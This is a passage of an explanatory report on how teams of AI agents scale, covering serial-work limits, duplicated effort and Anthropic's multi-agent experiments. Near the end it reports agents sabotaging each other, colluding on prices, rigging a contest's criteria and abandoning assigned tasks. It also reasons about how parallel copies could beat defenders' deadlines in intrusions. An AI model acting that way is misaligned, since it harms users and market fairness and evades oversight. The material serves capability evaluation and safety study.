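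Terminal-Bench 2.0 offers only partial checks while the agents work. In a task about setting up a mailing list, for example, agents can test whether people can subscribe, but the official grader also tests whether announcements arrive and people can unsubscribe. Park and colleagues suggest that such tasks effectively have a single stage. With one stage (m = 1), the team and the independent copies both finish when the first agent does, so the model predicts no benefit from talking.

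That fits the results. One agent solved 52.5% of tasks, two independent agents solved 62.4%, and a team of two solved 60.7%. The team solved only one or two fewer tasks than the independent agents, so the gap doesn't show that communication did harm. The comparison also favors the independent agents, because they submit two solutions and succeed if either is right, while the team submits one.

Even a perfect check doesn't guarantee that sharing progress will help. In *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs and proved them correct in Lean, whose checker accepts only valid proofs. The study compared 16 independent agents, each with up to 32 turns, with teams of up to 128 agents that had eight turns each and worked on separate parts of the proof. The independent agents solved more problems with three of the four models (74.1% against 66.7% with Claude Opus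 4.5), although the teams could use twice as many turns in total. The teams may have done worse because they divided up the proof instead of having several agents look for the same next step, or because each agent had few turns to recover from a mistake. The comparison can't separate these two explanations.

The last assumption is that agents keep searching in different directions after they share. If ten agents all build on the same advance in the same way, the team has fewer independent searches than members. In the worked example, this quickly destroys the advantage:

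| Independent searches among ten agents | Average time | Chance of finishing within two hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 hour | 99.5% |
| 5 | 2 hours | 54% |
| 2 | 5 hours | 0.8% |
| 1 | 10 hours | 0.005% |

At the bottom of the table, the team does worse than ten copies that never communicate, which have a 0.05% chance. The rules about claiming a slot and keeping one difference are meant to prevent this.

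### From two agents to a hundred

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested teams of up to 100 on 12 tasks, ranging from formal proofs to faster code for graphics processors. Most of the agents were copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model. They usually worked for 12 hours, each in its own workspace, and team members could post to a shared forum. On a task called Graph Node Classification, where agents build a program that sorts the nodes of a network into categories, the paper compares three ways of using 12 agent-hours:

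| Arrangement | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One agent for 12 hours | 52.7 |
| Team of two for six hours | 57.4 |
| Better of two independent agents for six hours | 57.6 |

A second attempt without any communication (third row) gained just as much as teamwork appears to in the first two rows, almost five points. A longer run added little because the single agent had already scored 52.0 after six hours. The six-hour figures were taken halfway through runs scheduled for 12 hours, and only ten of those were team runs. An agent that knew it had six hours might have paced itself differently.

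Communication did help larger teams. On the same task, a team of ten averaged 79.0, while the best of ten independent agents averaged 69.1. Teams of ten were ahead on 8 of the 12 tasks. On one of the graphics-processor tasks, the average team of ten wrote faster code than the best of 100 independent agents.

Teams of ten did badly on roughly the tasks we would expect from the stage model. On one, almost every attempt scored zero, so the agents had hardly any progress to share. On two others, the official judge scored the work only at the end, and the team lost clearly on one and won narrowly on the other. But teams also lost on two tasks that provided scores along the way. Each task also had only 10 or 11 team runs.

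Beyond some size, adding agents to a team lowered its score. Teams of 100 agents scored lower than teams of 64 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues ran such large teams, and on two of them the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 independent agents. Ten separate teams of ten beat the single team of 100 on all four tasks, by 8% to 30%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to agents copying each other's solutions. In one team of nine, six of the eight teammates resubmitted a newly posted solution within ten minutes, and eight of the nine agents finished with the same score.

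The evidence about large teams is limited. Teams of 50 or more had at most two runs per task. In teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index listed only the newest 100 posts and those the agent hadn't read, which may have caused some of the decline. Ten is also not always the best size, since both teams of 50 got a perfect score on Graph Node Classification.

Several small teams also do better for a statistical reason. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts is expected to score

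μ + σ × a_N

where a_N grows slowly with N, from 1.54 for ten attempts to 2.51 for 100. On Graph Node Classification, single agents have a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten have a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. The measured values were 81.5 and 95.1. One team of 100 is a single attempt, so it gets no benefit from luck.

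The way the agents communicated also mattered. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with an orchestrator that assigned all the work, teams of ten did worse than independent agents on all three reported tasks. The workers had to wait for instructions and could share findings only through the orchestrator. An orchestrator may be better suited to work that can be divided in advance, like the finance questions of Kim and colleagues, than to a search in which nobody knows where the next improvement will come from.

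One of the 12 tasks tests a dangerous ability by asking agents to exploit a flaw in a web browser, and awards up to 16 points for milestones. With Qwen3.8-27B, the best of 100 independent agents reached 6 points and the best of ten teams reached 7. Wang and colleagues warn that evaluations of single agents may understate what parallel teams can do. When they repeated the task with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, independent agents led until both groups reached the maximum of 16. A tester with enough independent copies of that model would therefore have seen the top score without building a team.

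## How serial steps and duplicated effort limit extra copies

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, teams of 100 agents scored lower than teams of 64. Copies in a large team can lose time waiting for others to finish, coordinating, or repeating work that another copy has already done. Computer engineers and economists worked out formulas for these losses long before language models existed.

### Amdahl's law

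Suppose a task takes one copy 100 hours. Five of those hours go to steps that must happen in sequence, such as making the plan and assembling the result, and copies can split the other 95 evenly. N copies then need 5 + 95/N hours. Ten copies take 14.5 hours, and 100 copies take just under six. With 1,000 copies, the task takes about five hours and six minutes, only 51 minutes less than with 100.

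To put this in general form, write s for the serial fraction, the share of the work that must happen in sequence. If one copy takes one unit of time, N copies still take s for the serial part and (1 − s)/N for the rest. The speed-up S is one divided by that total:

S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that the serial part of a task, the steps that must be done one after another, limits how much extra processors can speed it up. The same argument applies to copies of a model. As the number of copies grows, the speed-up approaches 1 divided by the serial fraction of the work. If 5% of the work is serial, 1,000 copies give a speed-up of 19.6, and no number of copies gives more than 20. If 20% is serial, the limit is 5.

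For AI agents, the serial part includes some of the thinking. A copy writes its tokens one after another, so if each step of an argument depends on the step before, a second copy can't start on a later step early. The serial part also includes waiting for results from outside the model, such as the output of a program that takes an hour to run.

Usually nobody knows the serial fraction s in advance, but a trial with a small team gives an estimate. If ten copies finish a task five times as fast as one, Amdahl's formula implies that s is about 11%, so no team could be more than nine times as fast as one copy. This estimate is too high if some of the lost speed came from poor organisation rather than serial steps, since a better-organised team of ten might have lost less.

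### Gustafson's reply

John Gustafson, who worked with a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories, replied in 1988 that people rarely use a bigger machine to do the same job faster. They use it to do a bigger job in the same time. Keep the 100 hours fixed, with five hours of serial work. In the remaining 95 hours, 1,000 copies do 95,000 hours of work. One copy would need 95,005 hours for all of it, so the team is 950 times as fast. The formula is

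S = s + (1 − s) × N

where s is now the serial share of the team's elapsed time. This doesn't contradict Amdahl. In the larger job, the five serial hours are only about 0.005% of the total work, and Amdahl's formula with that fraction also gives 950.

The speed-up from extra copies depends on whether the job can grow. Serial steps limit an attacker who wants to break into one particular company much more than one who would accept any of 10,000 companies, because the first job has a fixed size and the second grows with the number of copies.

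### When more copies are slower

Adding processors has made some real machines slower, although in both formulas an extra copy never does harm. mempko's *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* describes 1990s servers in which up to 64 processors shared one connection to memory. As engineers added processors, the work done per second rose to a peak and then fell sharply, whereas Amdahl's law predicts only that the gains get smaller.

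The missing term is the cost of coordination. In the 100-hour example, suppose that one orchestrator reads a report from every copy and needs 36 seconds (0.01 hours) for each. The total time in hours is then

T = 5 + 95/N + 0.01 × N

The fastest team has about 97 copies and finishes in just under seven hours. A team of 1,000 takes about 15 hours, slightly longer than a team of ten, because the orchestrator spends ten hours reading. A team of 10,000 is slower than one copy working alone.

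A hierarchy avoids most of this reading time. If each orchestrator reads ten reports and passes a summary up, 1,000 copies need three layers, and the reading adds 18 minutes instead of ten hours. That makes the team about 18.5 times as fast as one copy. But each summary may leave out something another copy needs.

Teams of agents vary widely in how much they lose this way. gu-log (2026) relays a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis on WideSearch, a set of tasks that involve collecting many facts from the web. A single Claude Opus 4.6 agent scored 64.8% at a total cost of $93. A team scored 53.8%, cost $131 and was slower. The test had only 30 tasks, with two trials each and another model as judge. Moonshot reported the opposite result for its Kimi K2.5 model, according to Doubleword's *Agent swarm*. Moonshot had trained an orchestrator specifically to split up tasks and run the parts in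 parallel. On BrowseComp, another web-research benchmark, its teams scored 17.8 points higher than a single agent, and Moonshot reported a 4.5-fold reduction in time. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, but a team that does worse than a single agent today may improve once developers train the model for teamwork.

### Duplicated effort and lambda

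Suppose 100 copies look for a flaw in a large program. There are 100 equally promising places to look, and each copy picks one at random without telling the others. The chance that no copy picks a given place is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The group examines about 63 places, and the other 37 or so copies repeat work. Covering 99 of the 100 places would take about 460 copies. Copies of one model probably do worse, because they tend to prefer the same places. If the copies claim places on a shared list, 100 of them can cover all 100 places.

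Economists who study research have a name for this kind of loss, "stepping on toes", and a simple formula for it:

speed-up = N^λ

If lambda (λ) is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed. If λ is 0, extra researchers add nothing. If λ is between 0 and 1, each extra researcher adds less than the one before, but the speed-up has no upper limit.

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, applied this formula to AI agents in 2026. According to Understanding AI, he puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and notes that economists find similar values for teams of people. At those values, 1,000 copies work 32 to 126 times as fast as one. If λ is 0.5, halving the time takes four copies, each working half as long, so the total work doubles. If λ is 0.7, it takes about 2.7 copies and a third more work.

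Here are the speed-ups from Ord's range beside those for a task with a 5% serial fraction:

| Copies | Amdahl, 5% serial | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 10 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 32 | 126 |
| 10,000 | 19.96 | 100 | 631 |

The table also shows that an estimate of λ is reliable only for teams about as large as those that produced it. On the task with 5% serial work, 100 copies are 16.8 times as fast as one, which corresponds to a λ of 0.61, near the middle of Ord's range. Someone who measured teams of up to 100 copies on that task and extrapolated with the power law would predict a speed-up of 69 for 1,000 copies, but the true figure would be 19.6.

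The value of λ depends on the task and on how the copies work together. In the stage model of Park and colleagues, ten copies that share checked progress with no overhead are ten times as fast as one, so λ is 1. If the ten copies work on the same ten stages without communicating, the luckiest finishes only 1.75 times as fast as a single copy, so λ is 0.24. According to Understanding AI, λ could rise as companies get better at training agents to cooperate, and it may already be higher for AI research because that work consists of long tasks with progress that agents can check along the way.

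A speed-up compares the team's time with the time one copy would need, so it has no meaning if one copy would never finish. This limits the use of λ in arguments about what one copy cannot do. A λ of 0.5 measures how well copies share work that one of them could do, and it can't rule out cases like the game LP85, where a larger budget for one agent didn't help.

### Ten agents with more time

The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document on tests and risks that Anthropic published with the model in September 2026) compares teams of different sizes. According to Understanding AI, the largest improvement came from going from one agent to ten, and gains beyond ten were much smaller. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

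Ord's formula gives an idea of how much more time that might take on a typical task. The table shows the hours each team would need to match 100 agents working for two hours:

| Agents | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 50 |

These figures are calculations, not Anthropic's measurements. They show that we should expect smaller teams to catch up if 90 extra agents mostly add speed. That would help testers, because ten agents on a long run could then stand in for 100 on a short one. But the teams that caught up had 10 or 30 agents, so their results don't show whether a single agent would also have caught up, which is what matters for single-copy tests.

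Extra agents may also help less with hard problems than with urgent ones. The futurist Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that this is usually the case, and he describes several rates at which returns could diminish. If output grows as a power of the number of agents, doubling the output takes four times as many agents at an exponent of 0.5, 32 times as many at 0.2 and 1,024 times as many at 0.1. If returns are logarithmic, each tenfold increase in agents adds only a fixed amount, perhaps five points on a test. Naam interprets the available experiments with larger teams as showing logarithmic or worse returns in how hard a problem the team can solve.

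His measure and Ord's aren't directly comparable, because Ord's λ concerns how soon a team finishes, while a test score concerns how much the team gets right. A score can also level off because it is close to 100%, or because the remaining problems need an idea that no copy of the model has.

### Intrusion and the defenders' clock

For an attacker with a deadline, the total speed-up matters less than whether the serial steps fit inside it. Suppose a task has a hours of serial work, b hours that copies can divide, and a window of W hours before defenders respond. The team finishes in time if a + b/N is at most W, so it needs

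N ≥ b / (W − a)

copies. If a is as large as W, no number is enough.

In the earlier example of a 200-hour intrusion with a 24-hour window, 14 copies can finish in time if ten of the hours are serial. If 23 hours are serial, it takes 177 copies, and if 25 are, no number of copies is enough. When the serial part takes nearly as long as the window, a small change in it matters more than a large change in the number of copies. A single-copy test that reports only failure omits what an evaluator would most need to know, which is how many hours of the work were serial.

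An intrusion's serial work includes reasoning, which a faster model shortens, and waiting for the target, for example until an employee logs in or a computer runs its nightly tasks. Extra copies can't shorten any one wait, but they can wait on many routes at once. Suppose an opening on any one route appears at a constant rate, after 48 hours on average. The chance of an opening within 24 hours is then 39%. With ten independent routes, the first opening comes after 4.8 hours on average, and the chance of at least one within 24 hours is above 99%. This works only because waiting times vary. If a system imposes a fixed 48-hour wait, ten routes are no faster than one.

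Trying many routes also gives defenders more chances to notice the attack. If each route has a 5% chance of raising an alarm, ten routes have a 40% chance of raising at least one, and 50 routes have a 92% chance. This is the pass@k formula applied to the defenders, who need only one success. An alarm may end the whole attack if every route targets the same company, but if the routes are spread across 50 unrelated companies, the attacker may lose only one target unless the companies warn each other.

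Defenders can also add serial steps on purpose. A bank that holds large transfers for a day imposes the same delay on one copy and on 1,000, as long as nobody can switch the rule off.

### Biological work

Laboratory work contains serial steps that no amount of computation removes. A cell culture that doubles once a day needs about ten days to grow a thousandfold. People have to order materials, wait for them to arrive and handle them. If growth, delivery and handling take up nine months of a year-long project, unlimited copies that did all the reading and planning instantly would shorten the project to nine months, a speed-up of 1.33 times.

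But copies may save laboratory time by preventing failures. If each round of an experiment takes two months and an inexperienced group fails three times before succeeding, the project takes eight months. If better advice lets the group succeed on the first try, the project takes two months, even though each round is no faster. Whether many copies can give such advice depends on whether they can recognise a good plan without trying it.

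The group could also run several versions of an experiment in parallel instead of one after another. That would require more space, equipment and trained people, which extra copies of a model don't provide. Purchases and hiring leave traces that authorities can look for.

A developer's judgement about biological risk may rest on a model's skill rather than on how long the work takes. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic concludes that the model has its CB-1 level of ability, which concerns making known chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones. It cites weaknesses that limit the model's ability to stand in for scarce human expertise. Many copies might compensate for such weaknesses if one copy can catch another's mistakes, so this kind of finding needs testing with teams of copies, unlike a ten-day growth time.

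### AI development

To develop a new model, an AI company's researchers try out ideas and then start a large training run, which may occupy the company's computers for weeks or months. Suppose a six-month cycle has three months of research followed by three months of training. Even if copies of an existing model did the research instantly, the training would still take three months, so progress would at most double in speed.

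Gustafson's reply matters here. A company with thousands of AI researchers could finish the same research sooner and also test many more ideas before each training run. Each new model would then include more improvements, even though the cycle would take just as long.

A company can also shorten or avoid a long training run. Researchers can test ideas on small models that train in hours, and run several tests at once. They can improve an existing model with a little extra training or a better harness instead of training a new one from scratch. All this takes computing power, which may run short before copies do.

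Models of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI faster and faster, depend on an assumption about how much extra researchers contribute. Naam compares two such assumptions. In an illustrative model, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assume that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, a λ of 1. In a 2026 paper, Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling effective research labour makes software progress about 2.6 times as fast, a λ of about 1.4. With Ord's range, doubling the number of agents makes work only 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. The gap grows with each doubling, so ten doublings multiply the speed by about 1,000 if λ is 1, but by only 32 if it is 0.5.

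Naam also points out that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If all the extra tokens went towards running more experiments, that would imply an exponent λ of about 0.1. But some surely went to other work, such as writing code and analysing results, and the number of experiments doesn't show whether they got better. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of λ, though it is a reason not to count tokens or copies as progress.

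People who work on these systems disagree about how fast AI research could become. Noam Brown, who leads much of OpenAI's public discussion of cooperating agents, doesn't expect such agents to make research 100 times as fast any time soon, but he doesn't rule out three times as fast, according to Understanding AI. If three times were the maximum, Amdahl's formula would imply that a third of the present work is serial. When Anthropic assessed Opus 5.5, it found no sustained doubling of its pace of development that it could attribute to AI. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI abilities to improve much faster within a year or two as AI automates the research. Christiano used to head safety at the US government's main AI agency and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

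### Reassurance or delay

These limits are most reassuring when a task has a firm deadline and a serial part that nobody knows how to shorten. If every method of attack takes at least 25 hours, a defender who changes passwords every day doesn't need to know whether the attacker has 100 copies or 100,000.

Diminishing returns also make speed expensive. If one copy costs $100 a day and would finish a task in 100 days, the task costs $10,000. With λ at 0.5, 1,000 copies finish in about three days and cost $316,000. With λ at 0.7, they finish in 19 hours and cost about $79,000. A small criminal group may be unable to afford a fast attack, but a government or an AI company could afford one.

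Without a deadline, these limits only delay the work. Even the maximum speed-up of 20 times in Amdahl's example cuts a year's work to about 18 days, and an attacker who can wait doesn't need a speed-up. The number of serial steps also depends on the method used to reach a goal, so a team that tries many methods may find one with fewer. Better models can also shorten the serial part by reasoning faster or making fewer mistakes that force them to start again.

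A developer who argues that a model can't do a dangerous thing in time needs to estimate the shortest serial path that any team could find, rather than the path one copy took in a test. This estimate is hard to defend because one shortcut would make it wrong. It is easier to defend when the wait comes from a physical process or a rule the defender enforces than when it comes from the time a current model takes to think.

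## Anthropic's experiments with up to 80 cooperating agents

In the formulas for serial work and duplicated effort, the way copies share a job is given, but in practice copies often have to work it out themselves. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of up to 80 Claude agents searched for security flaws, built games and competed for shared resources, usually with nobody assigning the work. Anthropic reports that agents already cooperate well when one uses another as a tool, sending it a prompt and getting back a result. They have more trouble as peers, when each has its own task and nobody is clearly in charge.

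### 266 flaws against 21

Anthropic gave each of 45 agents a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and told them all to find vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which findings were both valid and new. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code.

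With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 21. That is nearly 13 times as many for the team, but most of the gap has other explanations than teamwork. It splits into three factors:

- The team used 27 million tokens and the independent agents 6.5 million, which is 4.2 times as many.
- About half of the team's finds lay outside the core directories, the folders where Anthropic had told the independent agents to look. The wider search area roughly doubled the team's count.
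- Within the core directories, the team found about 1.5 times as many vulnerabilities per token.

Only the last factor could be evidence that cooperation made the search more efficient, and it is uncertain. "About half" is a rough figure, and a count as low as 21 could easily have been 15 or 27 in another run. Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable in tokens per vulnerability within the core directories.

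A fairer baseline would be 45 independent agents with 27 million tokens and permission to look anywhere. They might have found fewer than the team because they would have duplicated each other's work, but we can't tell from this experiment.

Only 12 vulnerabilities appear on both lists, and Anthropic concludes that the methods are largely complementary. But the independent agents found only 21 vulnerabilities, so the team found more than half of them. The nine it missed matter more for safety testing. The team missed them despite using four times as many tokens, so testing with a team doesn't replace testing with independent agents.

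The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many flaws both methods missed, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The team found 12 of 21 known flaws, or 57%. If it found the same share of all the flaws in the core directories, its roughly 133 finds there imply a total of about 230. The two methods together found about 142, which leaves about 90. The true number missed is probably higher, because flaws that are easy for every copy to find inflate the overlap.

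The agents built their own tools and learned to specialise in particular types of vulnerability. Anthropic predicts that such specialisation will eventually beat uncoordinated search. The team's rate of discovery stayed roughly constant throughout the run. This may be because tools and experience made up for the easy finds running out, or because the agents kept moving to code nobody had searched yet. Anthropic didn't run a team without the tools or the specialisation, so their contribution is unknown.

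Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation also thinks the two methods found similar numbers of vulnerabilities per token, but he argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that real attacks probably gain more from coordination. One agent can find a flaw in a single piece of code, but an attack may need to combine flaws that different agents found. A team can also take more actions before the defenders respond. Anthropic's experiment measured neither advantage, so the similar yield per token applies only to finding flaws.

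If independent agents find flaws about as well per token as a team does in the same code, a tester can estimate what a team would find without building one, as long as the independent agents get the same budget and search area.

### A game with connected parts

In the vulnerability search, one agent's mistake didn't spoil another's work. Anthropic next asked groups of agents to build a browser-based text fantasy game, where they depended on each other because a change to the combat rules, for example, could break the inventory. Groups of 10 to 80 agents worked for 12 hours with a forum and a shared code repository. Anthropic tested five models and three prompts. One prompt told agents to form teams, another specified which teams to form, and the third made one agent the chief executive.

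Agents proposed changes as pull requests, which become part of the program when someone merges them. For the older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of merged requests fell steeply as teams grew. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both completed few of them. The requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

Tests on a small team of agents can miss problems that appear in a larger one. Suppose each agent has one open change, and any two changes have a 2% chance of conflicting. A given change then avoids all conflicts 83% of the time in a team of 10 but only 20% of the time in a team of 80, even though the agents are just as good at programming. The 2% is hypothetical, and real teams can resolve some conflicts, but someone who tested only the team of 10 would have little reason to expect such a large drop.

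Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, mainly because their agents hardly touched each other's files. Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score, which is the average proportion written by other agents across the files an agent worked on, with more weight given to files where the agent wrote more. If an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, its score is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%, or 18%. If it wrote half of each file, its score is 50%. Small edits to other agents' files therefore barely raise the score.

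Sonnet 5 was the only model that merged most of its work while also sharing code. Its sharing score was high relative to other models' scores, but all the models scored low.

The games were all bad. They ran at speeds unsuited to human players, had baffling interfaces, and were very hard to learn. Neither the choice among the three prompts nor Sonnet 5's better cooperation made much difference. Anthropic attributes the games' low quality to the models' poor taste and their need for human direction. The share of merged work therefore measures how smoothly a team runs, not whether it can make a good game. Anthropic reports no game built by a single agent, so it's unclear whether the teams did any better than one copy would have.

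### Two agents and one piece of code

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, did compare one agent with two. They used pairs of requests that affect the same code. In a complementary pair, the two parts have to fit together. For example, one function must return data in the form that the other expects. In a contradictory pair, the obvious solutions clash, but a joint solution exists. The table shows how often Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests:

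| Arrangement | Contradictory pairs | Complementary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| An orchestrator that delegates each request | 58% | 77% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |

The orchestrator did almost as well as the single agent on contradictory pairs, which fits Anthropic's observation that agents handle each other better as tools than as peers. With weaker open-weight models, the drop was larger, from an average of 60% to 46%.

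In the game, Opus 4.8's strategy was to stay out of other agents' files, which these requests make difficult. In 58% of the parallel agents' failures on contradictory pairs, each agent's code passed its own tests but no combination of the two passed the joint tests, so testing each copy alone would have missed the failure. Much of the loss seems to come from each agent not knowing what the other has to do. When Mediratta and colleagues gave each agent the other's request word for word and told the two to solve both together, success on contradictory pairs rose to 56%.

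Earlier models had the same problem. In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on only about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent doing both parts. Messages between the agents reduced merge conflicts but didn't raise the success rate, which is another reason not to infer too much from the merging figures in Anthropic's game.

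### Thirty agents with the same idea

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 copies of one model started work at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) called "mvp-game-loop", although they could have chosen almost any name. In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked agents to create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which renders realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.

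Shared mistakes are a more serious problem than shared branch names, because they can defeat the purpose of having several copies. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) asked models to infer what a teammate wanted or believed, and measured how often three observers all got it wrong. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes were made by all three observers. A single observer was wrong 32% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 11% with the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5. All three were wrong 16% and 9% of the time, respectively, whereas independent errors would have given 3.4% and 0.15%. So when one GPT-5.4-mini observer was wrong, the other two were also wrong half the time, compared with about 80% of the time for Opus 5.5.

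The effect can be even stronger for estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.906 between the errors of two attempts by the same small model. By the effective-size formula, the average of 30 such estimates is worth about 1.1 independent ones.

This weakens peer review by copies, because the reviewer may miss what the author missed. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of coding agents that overlook similar security vulnerabilities. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all be Claudes. But using different models may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

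Shared habits can also do damage when each agent's choice would be harmless on its own. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. Without another way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that each contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, 2.4 million requests led to only 117 accepted jobs, or about one in 20,000. One program would take about 22 hours to send that many requests, but 30 would take 45 minutes. Someone testing one copy might see the program as a sensible way to get a job accepted quickly. Extrapolating from that test would overestimate what the group can do and miss a kind of harm that no single copy would cause.

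Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but agents that can agree on rules may also collude. In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold goods they had all bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Competition should push prices down towards cost. With a private channel, the agents began colluding almost at once and had set explicit minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

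Similarity had the opposite effect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. Although the agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Knowing that copies act alike therefore isn't enough to predict whether they will cooperate. The pricing game also shows that removing the message channel isn't enough to make copies independent for a test if they can see the effects of each other's actions.

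### Facts spread over four agents

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's five copies of Llama failed to pool their clues in a hidden-profile task, a test from social psychology in which the shared facts favour the wrong choice. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives the example of a town choosing an evacuation site. Everyone knows a bridge leads to a site with well-stocked hotels. One agent knows the river is just below the bridge, and another knows a dam upstream is about to release water.

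Anthropic gave groups of four agents such tasks about hiring, investments and buying property, and the agents discussed two options and voted. In groups of Mythos 5 agents, a majority chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. If four agents voted at random, a majority would choose the right option 31% of the time, so most of these groups gained little or nothing from their combined knowledge.

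The gap comes mainly from facts that nobody mentions. In the study by Li and colleagues, groups of GPT-4.1 agents succeeded in 3.7% of cases on 18 tasks, but in 92.6% when each agent had to disclose everything it knew in its first message. Groups succeeded in 80% of cases under a lighter rule, which had each agent share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong before the group decided.

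So a tester who saw a group of GPT-4.1 agents fail would have learned little about how the same agents would do with a better procedure. The improvement came from a few lines of instructions, which an attacker can also write.

Evidence is mixed on whether better models pool their knowledge better. Anthropic found that performance rose with intelligence, though most of the rise comes from one model, Mythos 5. Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well groups did. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) split problems between two copies of the same model and found that stronger models consistently lost less performance from the split. The weakest models succeeded about half as often as when one copy saw everything.

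One possible reason for the disagreement is that Sun and colleagues told the agents that each had only part of the problem, whereas Li and colleagues didn't. A capable model may be good at exchanging facts when it knows it must, but otherwise fail to suspect that it has information the others lack. Even agents that know they have to share can misunderstand each other. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes two copies of Grok 3 that tried to solve a maze together. One gave positions as row and column, but the other read them as column and row.

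Agents also need to judge which reports to trust. Anthropic tested this with one agent that had to choose between options such as routes, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent wasn't warned about the lies, but it could detect them by comparing the reports, which overlapped. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. A general instruction to be more sceptical might help against lies, but it could also make a group even more likely to ignore the one member that has the decisive fact.

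### Copies with conflicting instructions

In its last experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Over four hours, copies of every model tested came to assume that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they started sabotaging each other. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. A test with a single copy could easily have missed this behaviour, because there would have been no other copies to come into conflict with.

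Anthropic ran 120 trials per model. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most trials either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of trials ended in a truce. But agents running the more capable models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, sometimes forced the others out before reversing this and making peace.

Even a truce can change what the copies do for their users. In several trials, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest over which language ran fastest. In one trial, the agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their assigned tasks.

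## Large programs written by many coding agents

The games that Anthropic's teams built were bad, and the agents had no program that could detect this. In 2026, two people at Anthropic reported much better results with large programs whose behaviour a computer could check.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by the Anthropic researcher Carlini (February 2026), describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run. The agents produced about 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) for three kinds of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

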